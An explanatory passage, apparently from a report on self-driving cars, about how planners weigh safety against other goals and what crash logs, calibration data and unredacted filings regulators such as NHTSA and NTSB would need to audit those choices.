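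Companies may also be more likely to blame a wrong prediction than a low safety weight in their recall reports, because they can describe a wrong prediction as a defect and fix it. To blame the weight, they would have to admit that the car took the risk by design.

Some of the evidence is also confidential, because NHTSA allows companies to request secrecy for business information and supply a redacted version for the public. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, but the public copy has redactions. Some driving systems may have no single safety weight to disclose, because a neural network can learn the trade-off implicitly during training.

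If a planner uses a weighted score, a crash investigator would need the whole formula, including its units, horizon and time step, and any constraints or filters that can override it. The investigator would also need the forecasts and scores logged at the time of the crash, both for the chosen plan and for the main alternatives. They could then recalculate the decision with a better forecast or a higher weight on safety, and see which of the two would have changed it.

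Judging whether the forecasts are calibrated requires records of ordinary encounters, not just a single crash. To evaluate a change in driving style, regulators would need data on crashes, near misses, hard braking and miles driven for each software version and profile. The clearest evidence would come from a company randomly assigning the old and new versions to cars driving the same streets at the same hours.

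Some of this is clearly feasible, since Uber gave NTSB the predictions and planned actions from the moments before the Tempe crash. After that investigation, NTSB recommended that NHTSA make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them continually. These assessments could include the planner's score and the tests behind its weights. NHTSA can already receive an unredacted version under its confidentiality procedure, so its engineers could examine a safety weight without the company publishing it.
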